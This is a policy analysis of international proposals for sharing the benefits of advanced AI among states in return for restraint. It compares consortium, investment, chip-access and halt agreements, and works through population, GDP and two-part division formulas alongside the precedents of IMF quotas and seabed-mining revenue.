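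### Results from a joint laboratory

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give the whole task to one highly secure laboratory, perhaps in a country like Singapore that has good relations with both the United States and China. Every signatory would order the cloud companies on its territory to refuse other training runs above a set size. The suggested limit is 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of MacAskill's. In return, the signatories would share the benefits "equitably".

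The first benefits would be scientific. The laboratory would start with narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and use them to look for medical breakthroughs such as a cure for cancer. Sharing such knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. Profits would come later, if the laboratory built general AI that was safe to use. The paper provides for a mechanism to distribute them but gives no formula, and it sets aside the question of whether governments would agree to any of this.

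Knowledge that is easy to share is hard to withhold from countries that stay out of MAGIC. Once the laboratory published a new treatment, doctors in those countries could read about it too. The IAEA had the same problem with nuclear knowledge in the 1950s. The main penalty for staying out would therefore be losing access to AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them.

Members could exclude outsiders from the profits, but they might wait a long time to receive any. The laboratory would first try to match the abilities of existing AI with designs it could prove safe, and would stop if it failed. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this research could be slow. A government would therefore give up AI development immediately in return for an undefined share of the profits, which might arrive decades later or never. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that a say in how AI develops will also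 attract members, but for security reasons they expect few countries to take part in the most advanced research.

### Shares that a state can buy

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would have one or more companies develop AGI and let the whole world invest in them. The host country, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. A foreign state would have the right to buy a stake, up to perhaps 20% for any one country, but would not be promised any money.

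Bostrom separates profits from control by using different share classes. In his illustration, all shares earn the same profit, but class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy class A shares. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C, and the company might reserve class C for a few key parties.

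If 99% of the shares were class A and 1% were class C, a country that bought up to the 20% limit in class A would get a fifth of the profits but less than 2% of the votes. The United States could therefore offer even a rival a large share of the benefits while giving it very little power.

The scheme also changes what a state gains by cooperating, from money to influence. A government that rejected the framework could still buy class A shares and earn the same profit per share, so it would lose only influence. Bostrom suggests that the United States could offer the right to buy class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports.

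Many countries could not afford to buy many shares. At OpenAI's March valuation, half a percent of the company would cost about $4.3 billion. Norway, whose oil fund holds roughly $2 trillion, could easily afford that, but Chad could not. If the share price already reflects the profits investors expect, a buyer gains only when AI does better than expected. Shares bought at the market price can insure a country against being left behind by an AI boom, but they do not compensate it for restraint.

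Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares the schemes using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else. Taxes on dividends would spread the gains from open investment further, and governments or charities could buy shares for people without savings.

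This is a fair argument against nationalisation but a weak one against a promised share. A frontier state could combine the two by buying shares and giving them to other countries, which is close to what MacAskill proposes with his 10%.

Bostrom does not think foreign investment would end the race. The United States might keep the best AI from foreign shareholders for military reasons, and China could foresee this. He expects a stake to make rivals a little less hurried, and to change their minds completely only if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe.

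The main advantage of his proposal is that it needs no treaty. Anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, or in the companies that supply AI developers with chips.

### Chips and access to models

Frontier states and their allies already control the supply of advanced chips, so they could offer other countries access to chips without waiting for AI profits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. The countries that dominate the supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that passed this check. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear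 material in a similar way.

Countries that passed would be allowed to buy chips at full price. If a government spent $1 billion on chips for a data centre worth $1.3 billion to the country, the permission would be worth $300 million. It would be worth nothing to a government that cannot afford the data centre. The sellers also give up very little, since they are only lifting a restriction they imposed themselves.

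As a means of enforcement, though, chips work much like a yearly payment. A stockpile soon goes out of date as new generations arrive, so a country that broke the rules would fall further behind every year. The agreement would also leave ordinary electronics alone. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that these chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield would first give each of these chips an identity number in a central register, then add random audits, and later build in features that could confirm the chips' location.

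Belfield expects critics to object that the agreement would encourage smuggling, give other countries a reason to develop their own chips, and give some countries rights that it denies to others, as the nuclear treaty did. He also expects the objection that China and big buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that American export controls already have most of these effects, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. But China would have to satisfy an agency that he expects American allies to set up, probably without China.

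*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that member countries commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and using export controls to stop outsiders from undermining the first two commitments. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and poorer members could choose what they received. The options include cheap access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

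O'Keefe names no amounts and admits that nobody yet knows what an attractive and fair arrangement would look like. He wants the likely recipients to help write the terms from the start, because earlier programmes such as the IAEA's have disappointed many of them and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models. He therefore warns against giving members anything they could keep after leaving, such as model weights. Cheap access to a model on someone else's servers avoids this problem because the owner can cut it off.

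One French idea did include a percentage. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the AI summit in France, called for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. The mechanism was meant to promote solidarity rather than restraint, but the proposal suggests that governments might be open to discussing a fixed percentage.

In practice, the United States has mostly traded chips and access in separate deals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes multibillion-dollar partnerships that aim to put American companies at the centre of AI development in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended that the United States make more such deals, sort countries into tiers, and use chips as leverage over states that could take either side. By June 2026, 35 countries had signed a declaration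 on AI opportunity as the American-led Pax Silica group expanded, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

A separate deal can suit a rich buyer well, but it doesn't entitle other countries to the same terms. Some are keeping their options open. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Brazil and ten African countries are among the founders of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

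### An agreement to stop

The most demanding of the seven proposals offers other states the least. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, which might last decades. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

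Members would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and restrict research into better training methods. They would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to a site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies. MacAskill's limit would affect only a handful of developers.

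In return, Scher and colleagues suggest that members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They specify no amount of either and do not list a share of AI wealth among these incentives. The countries on the governing council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget, so other members would not have to fund the inspections. Countries outside the agreement could not own or run chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. They might also face economic sanctions, and harsher measures if they tried to build superintelligence.

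Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join for their own safety once they understand the danger. If they do, they won't need to be paid. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated would see only the drawbacks of joining, and the proposal would rely on pressure to bring it in.

A percentage of AI profits would be a weak reward for joining this agreement, because the agreement would stop the work expected to produce the largest profits. Existing models would still earn money, but the extraordinary wealth would have to wait until the halt ended. A country could reasonably ask for a written promise of a share in that later wealth before it joined, since the United States and China could each veto lifting the restrictions and would be best placed to profit once they were lifted.

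### The offers side by side

The table sets out what each proposal would mean for a state without frontier AI.

| Proposal | Who promises | What the state gets | What it must do | Amount | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, in Alexander's account | United States and China | Data centres, access to AI, part of future wealth | Follow the joint rules | Not given | Probably no new chips |
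| Forethought's draft treaty | Founding members | Free equity, access to AI, a pledge on sovereignty | Avoid large training runs and attacks on members | Part of 10%, half per country and half by population | No AI-related trade |
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | All signatories | Scientific results, perhaps profits later | Ban large training runs, help control chips | "Equitable" | No AI chips |
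| Open Global Investment, by Bostrom | Companies and their host government | The right to buy shares | Pay, and accept a framework to get extra votes | What it buys, up to perhaps 20% | Fewer votes |
| Chips for Peace, by O'Keefe | Members that gain most from AI | A choice of access, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI, help control chips | Not given | No frontier chips or models |
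| Secure Chips Agreement, by Belfield | Chip-producing states | The right to buy the best chips | Pass the agency's checks | What it can afford | No large chip orders |
| Halt agreement, by Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Security, access to AI infrastructure | Stop large training runs, open chip sites to inspectors | Not given | No unsupervised AI chips, possible sanctions |

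## Formulas for dividing the total among states

MacAskill's draft treaty combines two rules for dividing money among states, one giving every country an equal share and the other giving shares in proportion to population. If all states shared $1 trillion a year, India would receive about $5 billion under the first rule and $178 billion under the second.

Each state's population and GDP are enough to compare the possible formulas. The population figures below are 2026 projections from the United Nations' 2024 population report. Worldometer's *most populous countries* lists the large states, StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the world total, and StatisticsTimes' *Population of Tuvalu* (2026) covers one of the smallest states. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast in April that world output would reach $126.3 trillion in 2026, and the IMF has since raised its estimate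 to $128.0 trillion.

| State | Population | GDP | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349.0 million | $32.64 trillion | $93,500 |
| China | 1,412.9 million | $21.55 trillion | $15,200 |
| India | 1,476.6 million | $4.06 trillion | $2,750 |
| Nigeria | 242.4 million | $387 billion | $1,600 |
| Tuvalu | 9,362 | $83 million | $8,900 |
| World | 8,300.7 million | $128.0 trillion | $15,400 |

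### The candidate rules

- An equal share per state gives each of N states 1/N of the total. The UN has 193 members, so each would receive $1 trillion ÷ 193, or $5.18 billion.
- A per-capita rule gives every living person the same amount. This year that would be $1 trillion ÷ 8.30 billion people, or about $120 each. A state receives $120 times its current population, so its total changes as its population does.
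- A population rule fixes each state's percentage by its headcount on a base date. India's would be 1,476.6 ÷ 8,300.7, or 17.8%, and would stay there whatever happened to its population.
- An economic-size rule gives each state its percentage of world GDP. India's would be 4.06 ÷ 128.0, or 3.2%.

The per-capita and population rules give the same result in the first year and then diverge. Nigeria's population is growing by about 2.1% a year, while China's is shrinking by 0.2%. If those rates lasted ten years, a per-capita rule would raise Nigeria's share of the total from 2.9% to 3.3% and cut China's from 17.0% to 15.3%. A population rule would keep both shares at their first-year levels, but Nigeria would receive only $98 per person to China's $123 because its money would be spread over more people.

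### One family of formulas

All of these rules except the equal share per state belong to one family. Let P be a state's population and y its GDP per person. Its share of the total is then:

share = (P × y^t) ÷ (the sum of P × y^t over all states)

The exponent t sets how strongly income affects a state's share. At t = 0, y^t equals 1 for every state, so the total is divided by population and every state receives the same amount per person. At t = 1, the formula multiplies population by GDP per person, which equals GDP. A negative t gives more per person to poorer states, and t = 0.5 is a compromise between dividing by population and dividing by GDP.

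For the United States at t = 0.5, with population in millions and income in thousands of dollars, P × y^t is 349.0 × √93.5, or about 3,375. The same calculation for every country adds up to roughly 26,500. The United States therefore gets 3,375 ÷ 26,500, or 12.7%, of the trillion dollars. This is $127 billion, or $365 per American.

The table gives each state's yearly total, with the amount per person in brackets.

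| Rule | United States | China | India | Nigeria | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | $5.2bn ($15) | $5.2bn ($4) | $5.2bn ($4) | $5.2bn ($21) | $5.2bn ($553,000) |
| t = −0.5 | $9bn ($26) | $91bn ($64) | $224bn ($152) | $48bn ($199) | $0.8m ($84) |
| t = 0 (population) | $42bn ($120) | $170bn ($120) | $178bn ($120) | $29bn ($120) | $1.1m ($120) |
| t = 0.5 | $127bn ($365) | $208bn ($147) | $92bn ($63) | $12bn ($48) | $1.1m ($112) |
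| t = 1 (GDP) | $255bn ($731) | $168bn ($119) | $32bn ($21) | $3bn ($12) | $0.6m ($69) |

China gets a larger share under the compromise than under a division by population or GDP alone. Raising t from zero at first moves money mainly from poor countries to middle-income and rich ones, including China, but raising it further moves money mainly to rich countries and reduces China's share. That share is highest at almost exactly t = 0.5, so a Chinese negotiator could present the country's best outcome as a neutral midpoint.

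Another compromise is to take the plain average of the population and GDP percentages. This would give China $169 billion, about $39 billion less than t = 0.5 does. The United States would get $149 billion instead of $127 billion, and India and Nigeria would also gain. Two governments could therefore agree on a formula halfway between population and GDP and still disagree about tens of billions of dollars a year.

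### Equal shares for equal states

The argument for an equal share per state is that states are legally equal. Each has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and each would give up the same right to build dangerous AI. The rule also needs no statistics, so nobody can change the shares by manipulating data.

Dividing the total equally among states would give Tuvalu about 158,000 times as much per person as India. Tuvalu's $5.2 billion share would be more than sixty times its GDP. Few voters in India, or in the country paying, would accept this formula.

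The rule also rewards states for splitting up. If the United States dissolved into its 50 states and the UN admitted them all, the UN would have 242 members, and the former United States would collect 50 shares, or 21% of the total, instead of 0.5%. No country would break itself up like this for the money, but a region already considering independence would have an added incentive of $5 billion a year to leave. A treaty could prevent this by closing the list of recipients on a fixed date and making any new states divide the share of the state they came from.

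### The same amount for every person

An equal payment per person fits the view that everyone has an equal moral claim on the gains from AI. It is easy to explain and gives poor countries much more than they could get by bargaining. A payment of $120 per person would add about 7.5% to GDP per person in Nigeria and 0.1% in the United States.

A per-person rule gives little weight to a state's power or contribution. The United States would receive 4.2% of the total, although its companies build most of the best models. The rule can also give very small states too little. Tuvalu would receive $1.1 million a year, which might not cover the cost of complying with the agreement.

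Under a per-capita rule, governments also gain by having, or reporting, more people. At $120 per person this hardly matters, since raising a child costs far more, but at larger amounts it could matter a great deal. According to the investment platform Webull, under Plan A the US government would pay an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults abroad, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The $10,000 payment is more than six times Nigeria's current GDP per person. A government that received this much for each resident might welcome refugees, which would be good, but it might also inflate its census or make it harder to emigrate. Outsiders would struggle to check its population figures, because some countries go well over a decade without a census.

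Plan A pays only adults, which reduces the shares of countries with young populations. About half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with less than a third of people worldwide, so counting only adults would cut Nigeria's share by roughly a quarter. The plan also excludes China, on the grounds that it would be having its own AI boom.

### Shares by economic size

A GDP rule would add the same 0.78% to every economy, so it would not change the economic ranking of states. That makes it easier for powerful governments to accept. Its defenders can also argue that larger economies contribute more, through their research, their customers and the taxes that fund universities and power grids.

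GDP is a crude measure of both power and contribution, though. If contribution meant building AI, the United States would deserve far more than 25.5%, its share of world GDP, since its companies own most of the world's AI compute. The Netherlands has only about 1.1% of world GDP, although chipmakers everywhere depend on the Dutch company ASML. Dividing the total by GDP would also give an American 59 times as much as a Nigerian, so a rule meant to spread AI's gains would reproduce existing inequality.

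States could also disagree about which statistics to use. The example converts each currency to dollars at market exchange rates. The IMF also measures GDP at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, its April forecast of world output was $223 trillion instead of $126 trillion, and India's percentage would more than double. Even at market rates, Iran would receive 0.24% of the total using the IMF's figure for 2026 but 0.40% using the UN's for 2024. The IMF publishes no 2026 figure for Cuba, North Korea or Syria.

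### More for poorer states

The argument for a negative t is that poorer people need the money more. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth less to someone the more money they already have. If its value is inversely proportional to income, a dollar does about 59 times as much good for the average Nigerian as for the average American. At t = −0.5, a Nigerian would receive nearly eight times as much as an American.

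However, rich states would pay for most of this and get little back. The formula uses average income, so it can overlook many poor people in rich countries. Need is also a weak guide to whose cooperation is most useful.

If the GDP figures in the formula were regularly updated, the formula would also penalise growth. If Nigeria doubled its GDP per person, its payment at t = −0.5 would fall by about $56 a head, far less than the $1,600 gained. But if the total were $30 trillion a year, the payment would fall by about $1,700, leaving Nigerians slightly worse off than before. Governments would then have a reason to hide growth or avoid it.

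### Choosing the base year

Most of these bad incentives disappear if the treaty fixes each state's percentage using figures from before the negotiations began. No government can change its past population or GDP, although it can still argue about the figures. The difficulty is deciding which year to use.

The choice of base year can matter even for a formula based on population. The UN estimates that Ukraine's population fell by 8% between mid-2022 and mid-2023 because so many people fled the war. With $1 trillion to divide each year, a base date in 2023 rather than 2022 would cost Ukraine about $450 million a year for as long as the treaty lasted. Averaging population over several years would reduce the effect of such sudden changes. The treaty would also have to specify which edition of the UN's estimates to use, because new editions revise the figures for past years.

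A GDP rule is much more sensitive to the choice of date if AI makes some economies grow very fast. Suppose American GDP grew by 20% a year for a decade while the rest of the world grew by 3%. The United States would go from 25.5% of world GDP to 61%. If the rule used each year's figures, the annual American payment would rise from $255 billion to about $612 billion, while India's would fall from $32 billion to $17 billion. Just moving the base year from 2026 to 2027 would be worth $30 billion a year to the United States. The date matters less for a population rule, because in the AI Futures Project's scenario, output multiplies during the 2030s while the human population hardly grows.

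Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the leading AI country probably could outgrow all others combined, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely way to do this would be for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports. A GDP rule that used current figures would reward this effort, because the leader's share rises when other economies grow more slowly.

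Resources in space would add to the incentive to race if each state's share of the common fund rose with its GDP. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would soon have a far larger economy than any other. A state could therefore increase its share by seizing those resources first. This is a strong reason for an agreement meant to discourage racing to fix the percentages in advance.

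Fixed percentages go out of date. China had the ninth-largest economy in 1978 and the second-largest in 2010. If a treaty had fixed shares by GDP in 1978, China would have had good reason to abandon it. A treaty could instead schedule gradual changes, for example by starting at t = 1 and lowering t a little each year until everyone receives the same amount. Powerful states would get familiar terms at the start, poorer states would know when their terms would improve, and no state could profit by growing faster than the others.

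### Who counts as a person

A per-capita rule must also define who counts toward each state's population. Today this raises ordinary questions, such as whether a migrant counts in the country of birth or of residence. The definition would become much harder to settle if AI systems, or digital copies of human minds, came to deserve moral consideration.

Anyone with enough chips could copy such minds in minutes. Suppose the United States ran a billion of them and counted each as a resident. The counted world population would rise to 9.3 billion, the payment per head would fall from $120 to about $108, and the American share would rise from 4.2% to 14.5%. China could respond by making two billion. Payments meant to reduce racing would then encourage countries to compete by running more minds.

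A treaty could count only biological humans, but this might exclude beings whose lives matter as much as ours. It could give all the copies of one mind a single shared claim, which would remove the reward for copying. But after years of separate experience, two copies may be as different as two siblings, and someone would have to decide when a modified copy had become a new person. A treaty could also use each state's population on a date before any digital minds exist. This protects the other states best, but it gives digital minds no share of their own, so whether they benefited would depend on how each state spent its money.

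### Why a fair formula can fail as an inducement

A state signs if its share exceeds the minimum it would accept, whether or not the formula is fair. Forethought's racing example allows a rough test of this, in which a state with probability p of winning accepts anything above 10^(4p) of the 10,000 units at stake. If the trillion dollars a year is everything the winner would control, each unit is worth $100 million a year.

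Under a population rule the United States would get 4.2% of the total, or 420 units. The power of ten that gives 420 is 2.62, and 2.62 ÷ 4 is about 0.66. The United States would therefore refuse if it put its chance of winning above 66%. The same calculation gives these limits for both countries:

| Rule | United States refuses above | China refuses above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | 43% | 43% |
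| t = −0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| t = 0 (population) | 66% | 81% |
| t = 0.5 | 78% | 83% |
| t = 1 (GDP) | 85% | 81% |

If the two countries agree on their odds of winning the race, their chances add up to 100%, so at least one of them has a chance of 50% or more and would reject an equal share per state. Surprisingly, while the race is close, both countries should prefer equal amounts per person to racing, even though the United States has only a small part of the world's population. But if the United States thought it had an 80% chance of winning, it would reject every rule in the table except division by GDP.

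These limits depend on how much goes into the common fund. If the United States paid in 1% of its AI profits, equal payments per person would cost it little, and the formula would matter mainly to the recipients. The fund would then help persuade a country like Brazil to cooperate, but it would not prevent a race for everything else.

Among states without frontier AI, a fair formula pays some more than it takes to secure their cooperation and others too little. If the money were divided by population, the Netherlands would receive about $2.2 billion a year. It would refuse the deal if ending sales of chipmaking machines to China cost it $5 billion a year, even though its cooperation might be worth far more than that to the United States. India would receive $178 billion a year, probably many times what inspections would cost it.

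### A two-part rule

Negotiators could combine fairness and bargaining power by dividing the total in two steps. They would first give each state its minimum acceptable share, and then divide what was left by a formula. If T is the total, M the sum of all the minimums, m one state's minimum and f its percentage under the formula, that state receives:

m + f × (T − M)

If M is smaller than T, every state gets more than its minimum. If M is larger, no division can give every state its minimum. When states value every dollar equally, the rule gives the same result as the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how parties split the gains from a deal, with the formula's percentages as their bargaining weights.

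Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race and China 20%. Their minimums are then 1,585 and 6.3 units, or $158.5 billion and $0.6 billion a year. For the other 191 states, suppose each state's minimum is its cost of complying, and that these costs total $41 billion, including $2 billion for India, $200 million for Nigeria and $1 million for Tuvalu. All the minimums together come to about $200 billion. Dividing the remaining $800 billion by population gives each state about $96 per person on top of its minimum.

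| State | Minimum | Part of the remainder | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $158.5bn | $33.6bn | $192.1bn | $550 |
| China | $0.6bn | $136.2bn | $136.8bn | $97 |
| India | $2.0bn | $142.3bn | $144.3bn | $98 |
| Nigeria | $0.2bn | $23.4bn | $23.6bn | $97 |
| Tuvalu | $1.0m | $0.9m | $1.9m | $203 |

The United States would now sign, whereas it would have refused its $42 billion share under a plain population rule. Negotiators could also have satisfied it by raising t for everyone to about 0.63, but India would then have received about $73 billion, roughly half as much, and Nigeria less than $9 billion. The two-part rule leaves poor countries with more money because it makes an exception only for the one state that needs it and keeps the rest of the division equal.

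China's minimum is implausibly low for a government that fears domination. If both powers each insisted on 3,000 units, or $300 billion a year, the minimums would total $641 billion and leave $359 billion to divide. India's payment would fall to about $66 billion and Nigeria's to under $11 billion. Larger demands by powerful states in the first step reduce the share of the total that the fair formula distributes in the second.

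Minimums are also hard to measure, and every state would gain by exaggerating its own. For most states, auditors could limit the first payment to costs they can check, such as inspectors' salaries and lost exports. The United States and China would negotiate their minimums.

The first step pays the strongest state for what it could take by force, so the plain population rule is fairer. But if the leader would reject that rule and race, poorer countries could end up with nothing. A better remedy is to make racing less attractive, which lowers the leader's minimum. In the example, convincing the United States that the race carried a 10% risk of catastrophe would cut its minimum from $158.5 billion to about $76 billion. The difference would add nearly $10 a year to the payment for every person in the world.

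## Division formulas that states have already agreed or drafted

Governments have turned a principle of sharing into percentages before. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) divides financial rights among its members mainly by economic size. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, has drafted formulas based on population and poverty. Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global satellite network, divided ownership by how much each country used its satellites.

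### The IMF's quota formula

Each IMF member pays a quota into the fund. The quota determines most of the member's votes, how much it can normally borrow, and its share of any new reserve assets the IMF creates.

A formula adopted in 2008 guides the size of these quotas. It uses four measures: GDP, openness, variability and reserves, a combination that IMF staff describe as simpler and more transparent than what came before. Each measure enters as the country's percentage of the world total:

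share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Staff then scale the results to add up to 100%. GDP is a blend, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which helps poorer countries a little. Openness is the total of a country's payments to and receipts from abroad. Variability measures how much a country's foreign earnings and capital flows swing, as a sign that it may one day need a loan. The exponent favours small economies, raising the share of a country with 0.01% of the world total by about 40% relative to that of a country with 10%.

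The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) first quota formula was written to fit quotas chosen for political reasons. In 1943 the US Treasury official Harry Dexter White told the economist Raymond Mikesell roughly what the quotas should be: about $2.9 billion for the United States, half as much for Britain, and the next largest for the Soviet Union and China. Mikesell, by his own later account, worked backwards to a formula that gave those results. Sixty years later the bargaining was more open but still slow. In July 2003 the fund's directors broadly supported a simpler formula with at most four variables, according to IMF staff, but members took another five years to adopt one.

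The IMF's formula doesn't determine quotas by itself. A change needs 85% of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5%, enough to block it. Members whose shares would fall also resist changes. IMF staff preparing for one review therefore considered adding elements from outside the formula and limiting how far any member's share could fall. That review closed in 2020 without changing any quotas. In 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which left their shares unchanged.

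The shares therefore reflect an older world economy. China has 6.4% of the quotas, roughly half what the formula would give it, although it produced about 18% of world GDP in 2021. The 27 EU countries have 26%, well above their roughly 17% share of world GDP. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *What are Special Drawing Rights (SDRs)?* (2021), the G24, a group of developing countries, has asked for a shift towards emerging economies that would protect the poorest.

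An AI treaty could get stuck in the same way if changing the shares required the consent of the states whose shares would shrink. Scheduling the changes in the original treaty would avoid having to ask those states again.

### How the IMF divided $650 billion

In August 2021, the IMF created about $650 billion in special drawing rights (SDRs) and allocated each member an amount worth 95.85% of its quota. SDRs are reserve assets that a government can exchange with other governments for dollars, euros or other major currencies. An SDR is more like a permanent credit line than a gift, because a government that exchanges it pays interest on the amount.

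The table uses figures compiled by the European think tank ECDPM (2022). The low-income countries are part of the emerging and developing group.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | $375bn | 58% |
| Emerging and developing countries | $275bn | 42% |
| Low-income countries | $21bn | 3% |
| United States | $113.3bn | 17.4% |
| China | $41.6bn | 6.4% |
| Africa | $33.7bn | 5.2% |

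The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calculated that Switzerland received about $900 per person in special drawing rights (SDRs) from the IMF, and Bangladesh about $10. If the IMF had divided the SDRs in proportion to population, Africa would have received about $115 billion.

But poor countries did well relative to the size of their economies. The National reported that the allocation was worth as much as 6% of GDP in some low-income countries. Africa's 5.2% share was also more than the roughly 3% it would have received under a division by GDP alone, though far less than under a division by population.

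American consent mattered more than the formula. The first Trump administration had blocked an allocation, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Opportunity lost* (2021). The one that went ahead was small enough for the US government to support without a vote in Congress, as the South African news site Daily Maverick explained. Once the United States agreed, the IMF could act within months because it already had quotas to use. A poor country that held out for a fairer formula would have risked getting nothing during a pandemic.

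Many rich countries had no use for their new reserves, and in June 2021 the G7 endorsed a plan to redirect $100 billion to poorer ones. By January 2022, ECDPM had counted $45 billion in pledges. China had offered about a quarter of its allocation, Britain and France a fifth each, and the Netherlands 3%. ECDPM listed no pledge from the United States. Most of the money was to be lent through trusts that the IMF manages. Two years after the allocation, some countries were still failing to deliver, according to Central Banking's *SDR allocation boosted global economy*.

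The amounts set by rule arrived at once and in full, while the voluntary correction came late and fell short. A poor country should therefore probably choose a modest fixed share of AI wealth over a promise of later generosity.

### The common heritage of the seabed

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of humankind", according to the United Nations' *Mineral resources*. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea. Under Article 140, mining there must benefit humanity as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority must share the financial proceeds equitably, with particular regard for developing countries.

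Negotiators agreed on this principle without working out what it meant in percentages. The International Seabed Authority's Finance Committee did not take up the question until 2018. The Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* presents three draft formulas from the committee's consultants.

The first draft gives each member a share proportional to its population divided by its income per person. In the algebra used earlier for population and GDP rules, this is t = −1, so a country with half another's income per person gets twice as much per person. Ghana, for example, had 0.437% of the members' combined population and an income of $1,488 per person, while the average across members was $14,359. Dividing the average by Ghana's income gives a weight of 9.65. Ghana's share of the money is this weight times its population share, divided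 by the sum of the same product for all 167 countries. The result is 0.66%, about 50% more than Ghana would get from a division by population.

The consultants also had to decide how strongly to favour the poor. They treated countries' contributions to the UN budget as an income tax and assumed that members meant to make equal sacrifices. From this they worked out how much more a dollar must be worth to a poorer country. The result was an exponent of about 1 on income, which the first draft uses.

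Basing the formula on UN contributions is a clever way to find a rule that states have already accepted, because they set those contributions without thinking about seabed revenue. But the contributions are also a political bargain, with each country's share capped at 22%. And a government that accepts a progressive rule for the UN's fairly small budget might refuse the same rule for a trillion dollars.

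### Why the committee asked for other drafts

The first draft would have given India 30.8% of the money and most members very little. After the committee discussed this in 2019, the consultants drafted two alternatives. One keeps the formula but adds a minimum share of 0.001% and a maximum of 16.31%, which is the largest share of the Authority's budget that any member pays. The other takes the square root of each country's population multiplied by its income weight, which cuts the largest share to 7.8%.

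The next table compares the first draft with the square-root draft, using slightly different data taken from a 2022 policy brief by the International Seabed Authority.

| Member | Share of population | Income per person | First draft | Square-root draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 5.90% | 3.34% |
| Pakistan | 3.19% | $1,535 | 5.38% | 3.18% |
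| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01% | $5,475 | under 0.001% | 0.0125% |

The consultants rank the square-root draft as the fairest because it produces the least inequality among states. By that measure, a formula is fairer the closer India's total is to Tuvalu's, even though India has more than 100,000 times as many people. A Somali would receive 18 times as much as an Indian under the first draft, which matches the gap in their incomes, and about 41 times as much under the square-root draft. The square-root draft would also reward countries for splitting up, since two equal halves would together collect roughly 40% more than the whole country.

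When the consultants raised the exponent on income from 1 to 2 to favor poorer countries more strongly, more members lost than gained, because a few received very large increases. A similar change to the formula in an AI agreement could make it harder to persuade many poor countries to sign.

Whatever the formula, members would divide only what remained after other claims. The Authority's running costs come first, followed by a fund for developing countries whose own mines lose business to seabed mining. Members might also ask for a refund of the $144 million they paid in between 1998 and 2020. The International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021) also discusses countries that never joined. The committee thought it unfair for them to benefit equally, since members had supported the Authority for years, and it drafted its formulas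 for members only.

### Why no seabed money has reached anyone

The Authority has had no mining revenue to distribute. It had approved no commercial mining contract by February 2026, according to a study commissioned by Greenpeace (2026). dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported that the Authority's annual session that summer ended without agreement on mining rules.

Members have not chosen a formula either, and some of the money may never go to governments. The Authority's secretariat has been asked to develop a common heritage fund, which could spend the proceeds on shared purposes such as deep-sea research. In July, Jamaica, Brazil and others insisted that the fund not rule out other ways of sharing the proceeds, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

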